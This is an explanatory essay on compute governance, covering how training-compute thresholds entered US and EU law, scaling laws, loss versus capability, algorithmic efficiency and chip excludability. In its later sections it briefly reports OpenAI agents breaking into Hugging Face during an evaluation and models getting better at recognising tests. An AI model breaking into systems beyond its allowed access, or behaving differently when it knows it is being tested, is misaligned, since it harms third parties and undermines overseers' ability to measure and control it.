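# Why training compute became the basis for compute governance

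## What training compute is and how it entered the law

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, or "compute". Some of its rules cover who may buy advanced chips and who must tell a government about owning them. Others apply to the AI models themselves. Developers make a modern AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data, and the total is the model's training compute. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used this total to decide which models and companies carry special legal duties. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25.

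An operation count is an odd basis for regulation because it describes how a developer made a model, while a legislature presumably cares about what the model can do. The case for using it rests on several claims about chips, companies and the economics of training, and these claims do not all support the same policies.

### Inputs, stages and the unit of measurement

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research organisation in Oxford) and a number of universities. The paper starts from the three inputs that Ben Buchanan called the "AI triad" in 2020: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material. Algorithms are the procedures that developers apply to it, including the model's structure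 and training method. Compute is the hardware that carries out those procedures. Human talent is a secondary input that underlies all three, and sometimes it contributes most to an advance. The researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors.

A model passes through four stages. In design, developers choose its general structure, its dataset and how often training will pass over each piece of data. In training, the model learns from that data by adjusting its numerical parameters, or "weights". In enhancement, also called post-training, developers fine-tune the model on narrower material or apply reinforcement learning, which uses feedback on the model's outputs to adjust the weights further. In deployment, people use the model. Each use is an "inference", and the operations it takes are inference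 compute. As of early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, the first large round of training took the most compute in development, and enhancement typically took much less.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored as an integer scaled by a power of some base (12.345 as 12345 × 10^-3, for instance). The American rules count integer operations too. A FLOP total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need roughly 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days, or longer in practice,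 because real workloads run below a chip's peak speed.

### Lever and yardstick

Policymakers use compute in two ways. They control access to it, either by restricting it or by providing it. The US export rules of October 7, 2022, for example, prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, while a public computing cluster gives academics more access. Policymakers also use compute to decide which models a law covers. A threshold of 10^26 operations identifies models whose developers must meet certain requirements, without restricting anyone's access to chips. Those requirements may have nothing to do with hardware, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident.

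Sastry and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote. Their main text explains that compute is easy to quantify in terms of hardware, since one can count chips and look up their speed and memory. In the footnote, they add that one can also quantify an AI system by the compute used to train it, and that this is a standalone criterion for applying rules "that do not leverage compute". The two uses can support each other. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster knows whether its owner could train a model above a given threshold, and evidence from the hardware could help check the total that a developer declares.

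Much confusion in this debate comes from overlooking that footnote. Chip smuggling is a serious problem for export controls, but it hardly affects the case for a threshold, which counts operations regardless of whose chips performed them. Conversely, if small models turned out to be dangerous, a threshold would miss them, while an export control would still deny its target the largest clusters. When an argument about "compute governance" doesn't specify which of the two it means, people can easily mistake evidence about one for support for the other.

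### The argument in five premises

Taken whole, the case for building regulation on training compute has five premises.

1. **Training compute tracks capability.** Researchers have found "scaling laws": for a given architecture and algorithm, a model's performance on its training objective improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Sastry and colleagues go further and call the amount of compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, all else equal.
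2. **Chips are excludable and detectable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Chips are also rival goods, since one user's computation takes up capacity that nobody else can use at that moment. And large clusters need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can notice.
3. **Compute is quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, and a developer can express a whole training run as one number.
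4. **Chip supply and frontier training runs are concentrated.** One company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Few developers can afford the largest runs.
5. **Training is the stage at which a developer must spend large compute.** A frontier model comes into existence only after one very large outlay. Afterwards a single copy may need no more than a few dozen chips. A regulator who waited for deployment would have to look for many small uses, some of them by people who had copied or stolen the weights.

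The fifth premise concerns the compute each developer needs to train a model before anyone can use it, not training's share of all AI compute. Sastry and colleagues write that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024, because so many people were using the models.

Withholding chips and setting a compute threshold rely on different premises in this list. Withholding chips works only if chips are excludable and hard to get elsewhere, so it needs the second premise and the half of the fourth that deals with supply. A threshold needs neither. It needs the first premise, because otherwise it would sort models by something irrelevant. It also needs the third, because otherwise nobody would know which side of the line a model falls on. The other half of the fourth premise, about the small number of frontier runs, keeps a threshold from burdening universities and small firms. Both uses depend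 on the fifth premise.

The case for governing hardware differs from the case for training compute thresholds. Sastry and colleagues credit compute with detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain, which mainly describe hardware. Pistillo and colleagues, who write only about thresholds, give a list that barely overlaps. They argue that training compute corresponds to performance, that it is objective and essential for training, that developers can estimate it before a run and others can verify it afterwards, and that it singles out expensive systems. Even so, they want a threshold to serve only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

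Compute is also supposed to be a better target than the alternatives. Sastry and colleagues rate each input to training, and the trained model that comes out, on their four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
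| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. Algorithms score low because ideas spread freely once published; the paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent scores low on quantifiability because the available measures are poor (citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers). Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a state may govern people's skills.

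Quantifiability is the row that matters most for thresholds, and its "High" rating slightly overstates the case for them. The supporting argument is about chips. According to the same footnote that separates the two uses, the available measures of training compute are "not yet fully standardized".

### From research papers to an executive order

Sastry and colleagues (2024) name Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) among the first works to point out what compute could mean for governance. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published an analysis of AI and compute the same year. Sastry and colleagues cite it, among other works, to date the start of the deep-learning era to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train models on graphics processors. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, and Miles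 Brundage and colleagues (2020) and Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) worked on how to quantify training compute. The export rules of October 2022 then made compute a tool of American foreign policy.

Using training compute to decide which models to regulate became a common policy proposal in 2023, and Pistillo and colleagues list the proposals. In May OpenAI suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing superintelligence, and three days later Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for defining which models to regulate. In July Gillian Hadfield and colleagues called for a national registry of large models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues named compute thresholds as one option for identifying models that might have dangerous capabilities. In October Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud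 companies check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Hadfield, Anderljung, Egan and Heim all co-wrote the Sastry paper a few months later, so the standard defence of compute governance comes in part from people who had already proposed such rules.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first compute threshold with legal force. Companies training or planning a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government and share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second if it was in a single data centre and had fast enough internal connections. A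 cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

No publicly known model had crossed 10^26 when the order appeared, though one appeared to meet the biological threshold. Sastry and colleagues write that the order was meant to catch future developments. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, but by then the 10^26 threshold had appeared in other texts.

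### How the number spread

The European Union set a lower threshold in its AI Act, adopted on June 13, 2024, which places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In March 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four existing systems above the European threshold (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Inflection 2) and none above the American one in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*.

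California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over three months after the executive order. The bill repeated the order's phrase, "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The legislature added a second test, a training cost above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and convened a working group on frontier models. The group's report led to a much lighter successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

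New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, also with a 10^26 threshold and a $100 million cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers, and the New York definition given by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, matches California's almost word for word. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. That statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same trigger.

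California and Illinois impose their heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", defined as those with annual revenues above $500 million. New York also has a separate tier for large developers.

| Measure | Training-compute trigger | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Notify the federal government of training; share red-team results; separately, report large clusters | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
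| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Additional requirements, including model evaluation and incident monitoring | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | All frontier developers: publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 1, 2026, per Alston & Bird, a law firm |
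| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency requirements; incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: publish safety protocols; file a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | All frontier developers: transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk. Large developers: file a disclosure statement from 2027; publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Enacted; duties for large developers phase in during 2027 and 2028 |

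All five use training compute mainly as a measure. None of them caps the compute a company may use or forbids a training run because of its size. The closest thing to a prohibition is in Illinois, where from 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. California's law does act on compute itself in one small way, through a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but access to the cluster does not depend on the threshold.

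### What the drafters gave as reasons

The drafters left little explanation of why they chose 10^26. SB 53 includes findings about the law's purpose but none about the number. The legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, which explains why the threshold is high but not the exact figure. It also acknowledged in the findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that these may require further legislation. So the legislature treated 10^26 as a description of the frontier in 2025 and did not claim that models below it would stay safe.

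The closest the statute comes to a reason for using compute is in its instructions for revising the definition. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider how far developers can know before training whether the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These three considerations are close to the advantages that Pistillo and colleagues find in training compute. The department must also take into account similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature removed that power to address opponents'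 concerns, and now only a new statute can change the definition.

The record shows that the later states, New York and Illinois, chose the threshold for uniformity. Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely tracking the other two states' definitions and thresholds. The 10^26 figure therefore seems to have passed from the executive order through SB 1047 into three states' laws largely because earlier texts had used it. Uniformity is a good reason from the viewpoint of a company that has to comply in several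 states, but the agreement of three legislatures is weak evidence that the figure is right, since the second and third were following the first.

A July 2026 analysis on the legal news site Mondaq puts a handful of models above the 10^26 threshold and cites projections by unnamed analysts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, a threshold that covered no models in 2023 would cover many by the end of the decade without legislators voting to widen it.

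The federal government has moved away from both the state laws and their use of training compute as the measure. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A later order set up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" and, according to Mondaq, gave no compute figure. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

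## Does training compute track capability and risk?

A threshold of 10^26 operations makes sense only if the models above it differ from those below it in a way a legislature should care about. This premise combines three claims: more training compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss makes the model more capable, and a more capable model is more dangerous. The evidence gets weaker at each step, as even defenders of thresholds admit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks".

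### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92, and raising that probability to 50% would lower the loss to about 0.69.

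In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is training compute, C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, and α is about 0.05, so long as the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^-0.05 is about 0.89. This relationship held over several orders of magnitude, so a developer could train a few small models, extend the curve and forecast the loss of a model too expensive to train as a test.

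Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They wrote the loss as a function of the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and about four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks, even though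 the two models took the same amount of compute and would have fallen on the same side of any compute threshold.

Training compute predicts loss well for a given method, but methods change. The relationship also covers only pre-training, the first large pass over data. Heim and Koessler wanted to exclude everything after pre-training from the compute count, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. But they also cite estimates that enhancements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, a developer could make a model much more capable while adding little to its total compute.

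### From loss to capability

A loss figure is of little use to a regulator until somebody knows what models with that loss can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using loss measured on an internal dataset. Small drops in loss came with very large gains in ability. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

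Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. Lower loss has generally gone with greater ability, but nobody can predict particular abilities from the curve, least of all the dangerous ones that a law would most need to address.

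Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits tied to loss and other measurements. The answer came a month later from Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan set the loss figures for OpenAI's models against their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the results:

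| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. Developers produced these differences through reinforcement learning and, in the reasoning models, also by using more compute each time someone uses the model. Pachocki concedes in his own list of drawbacks that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering the loss at all.

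*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability and no upper bound. A lower bound justifies a closer look at models with a low loss, since they are at least fairly capable. But a threshold also exempts every model on the other side of the line, and a legislature needs some assurance that those models are not very capable. Loss doesn't provide that assurance. Training compute predicts capability largely through loss, so it does no better unless the count includes reinforcement learning and that stage takes a lot of compute.

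Companies measure loss on different data, so their loss figures can't be compared with one another. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a worry that OpenAI's loss curve does not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Taken at face value, though, the curve hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On thezvi's reading, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

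### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why a more capable model is riskier. First, many abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Second, people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so more is at stake when it fails.

Both reasons are sensible, but risk depends on more than capability. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, lists factors that an operation count leaves out, including the model's training data, the setting in which people use it and its developer's safety work. For example, a model poses a different risk as a homework helper than as an agent with access to a company's servers.

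Larger models sometimes behave better than smaller ones. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall as its pre-trained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that these scores are hard to compare because models have become better at recognising tests. A model that misbehaves less often may also do more damage when it does. Training compute bears mainly on how much harm a model could do, which is a separate question from how likely it is to do it.

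Training compute most clearly fails to track capability and risk in specialised models. A model trained on protein or genome sequences needs no general knowledge, and its developers can build a leading model in their field with far less compute than a chatbot takes. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is a hundredth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and the three states' definitions cover only general-purpose models anyway. Scaling laws compare models of the same kind, so they can't be used to compare an operation spent on English prose with one spent on viral genomes.

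A model's training data can affect its risk more than the amount of compute used to train it. The Arc Institute's researchers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, to make it less useful for designing pathogens. This hardly changed the compute total but may have greatly reduced the risk. The 2023 executive order partly accounted for the effect of data by setting a lower compute threshold for biological models, but the three state laws have no such threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that low-compute models can pose significant risks and leave those risks partly to other regulation, which is reasonable only where such regulation exists.

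### Hooker's objection and the reply

The best-known attack on compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that governments overestimate anyone's ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. Pachocki's remarks on his own company's curve now support her argument about prediction.

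Cohere's policy paper summarises evidence that cleaner data, fine-tuning, tool use and new architectures all improve models without a matching rise in training compute. Small models often beat large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

This comparison overstates the difference in compute, which depends on training tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens shows that Falcon took about five times as much compute, rather than 22 times. Even so, the small Llama outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, and it appeared only about seven months later.

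Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they want it to serve as an "initial filter". A developer that crosses it should have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. If a law imposes some precautions at the threshold itself, the developer should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary. A filter can be an inaccurate measure of risk as long as it is easy to apply, available early and right often enough. Measures that track risk better are much harder to apply before a model exists.

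Cohere's paper unintentionally supports this reply. It contrasts compute thresholds with well-founded thresholds in other fields, such as the cut-off for low birth weight, but that cut-off is also a filter. Many babies below it are healthy, and it prompts a doctor to look more closely.

The reply works well when the filter catches a harmless model, since the developer only spends some money on tests, but badly when it misses a dangerous one. In that case nobody has to notify anyone or run an evaluation, so the closer examination that was supposed to make up for the filter's crudeness never starts. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest where capable models fall below the compute threshold. How often that happens depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from less compute.

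### Algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of capability by g every year. After t years, a capability that once took C operations takes C / g^t. The time until it takes a tenth as much is

t = ln 10 / ln g

At g = 3, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At g = 6 it takes about 1.3 years.

The standard estimate of g comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. From more than 200 evaluations of language models dating from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months, or close to 3x a year. Their 95% confidence interval is wide, with halving times from about 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to the 10^26 threshold, which dates from October 2023:

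| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP achieves what took 10^26 | FLOP needed in October 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x (halving every 14 months) | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3x (halving every 5 months) | 1.4 years | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could now use less than a fifth of the compute to match the models that the executive order was meant to cover. At 3x a year, a model that capable would also fall below the EU's threshold.

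Ho's team measured how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out most of what post-training adds. Later work that uses benchmark scores has produced higher figures. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published estimates somewhat above the older ones but broadly consistent with them. The same month Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, argued tentatively that the rate might be as high as 60x a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in under seven months. Scher was measuring how much less compute developers need to match a capability that already exists, which is easier than reaching it first because they can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs. Catching up is the relevant case for a threshold, though, because if the first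 model with some dangerous ability is above the threshold, what matters is how soon somebody can build a second one below it.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown responded to this worry in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They argued that greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability (the access effect), but also lets every developer get more from the compute it already has (the performance effect). If methods become three times as efficient, a company that uses 10^25 operations gets results that previously required 3 × 10^25, and one that uses 10^26 gets results that previously required 3 × 10^26. The second company still has ten times the effective compute of the first, so new abilities should still appear first in the largest runs, where a regulator can study them before they spread.

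This is a good argument for watching the largest training runs, whatever their size, but a poor one for any fixed compute threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at some absolute level of ability, such as being able to give real help in making a weapon, the smaller company also reaches that level, about two years later at 3x a year. The delay helps only if governments use it to prepare. The argument also assumes that the leading companies use their best methods in their largest runs.

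Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to change gradually, and they did not think it obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. There are also two reasons to raise it: evaluations may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper compute brings more small developers over it.

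### GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026

Part of the shift was abrupt. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs lead to better models, just as the major companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Each previous generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) rates this as very likely, though it is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published either total.

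Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods, now common in reasoning models, that made additional post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch cautions that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. If it is roughly right, the new methods saved about as much compute as two years of efficiency gains at 3x a year.

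OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, the training data and the spare compute for experiments. Chips were also scarce. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch estimates in the article that such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. Although the final run was smaller, OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose that year.

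Epoch expected the dip to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, after which further gains would require bigger budgets again. OpenAI's loss curve does fall steeply in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute, so we can't tell from the curve alone how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

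GPT-5 was not the only exception. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold every year. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best ones. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

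A more serious challenge to the 10^26 FLOP threshold came on December 4, 2026, from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report of his statement. He added that as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, capability could rise even faster without much growth in the size of training runs.

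McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. The figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a later clarification by McCandlish. It is less clear whether the company counts the compute for synthetic data, or for a larger model whose outputs help train a smaller one. "Most" also allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with totals above 10^26 for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5.

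There is still some reason to believe the claim. McCandlish said that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively, and he used it to argue for a lower threshold that would cover more of the company's own models. But the claim is also flattering, since it fits Anthropic's belief that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan repeated it the same day, but this adds little because he works for the same company. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered his estimate after the announcement. If a well-informed observer can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator without access to a company's records can't tell whether a model is above the threshold.

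If McCandlish is right, some of the most capable models of 2026 are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its larger models, but a company that never trained a model above the 10^26 threshold would have no duties under these laws, however capable its models were. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish also said that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

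Nesov's reply also gives the best argument for continuing to use compute in some form. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods discovered since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Compute still limits what a developer can build with the methods available at the time. For a threshold to work, someone has to know what those methods are and adjust the threshold as they improve. In California, the legislature has reserved the power to make that adjustment.

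## Excludability and detectability of computing hardware

The second premise of the case for compute governance is that chips are excludable and detectable, which depends on their being physical objects. Chips are harder to spread than better training methods because someone has to make, ship and install each one. Training methods spread through papers, shared code and people changing jobs, and no government has found a reliable way to stop that spread.

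Economists call a good excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everybody else. A good with both properties, such as a loaf of bread, is a private good, and a good with neither, such as street lighting, is a public good. A television channel can be excludable without being rival, because its owner can block people who don't pay, but one more viewer takes nothing from the rest.

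| Good | Excludable? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Yes: the holder can disconnect it from the network or the power supply | Yes: it performs a limited number of operations per second |
| Hour of rented cloud computing | Yes: the provider can refuse a customer or cut one off | Yes: nobody else can use that capacity in that hour |
| Dataset | Only while its holder keeps it private | No |
| Published algorithm | No | No |
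| Model weights | Only while the developer keeps them secret | No |

Because chips are rival, the number in existence limits how many large training runs can go on at once. Rivalry also helps expose theft. A hacker who takes over a company's chips uses capacity and electricity that the company can monitor, and Sastry and colleagues point out that the company can expel the hacker after noticing. Someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never find out, and expelling them doesn't bring the copy back.

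### The attempt to control cryptography

The standard example of a failure to exclude people from an algorithm is RSA, an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1977. A recipient picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with an exponent e. To send a message M, written as a number, anyone can compute

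C = M^e mod n

which is the remainder after dividing M^e by n. The recipient recovers the message as M = C^d mod n. The secret exponent d is easy to work out from p and q, but nobody has published a practical way to find it from n and e alone when the primes are large enough. That is nearly the whole method. A person who has read it can use it, teach it or print it.

*On the growth of cryptography* (Rivest, 2026) dates the technical memo to April 1977 and the journal article to February 1978. In between, *Scientific American* described the method, and the inventors offered the memo to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests, according to a history of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

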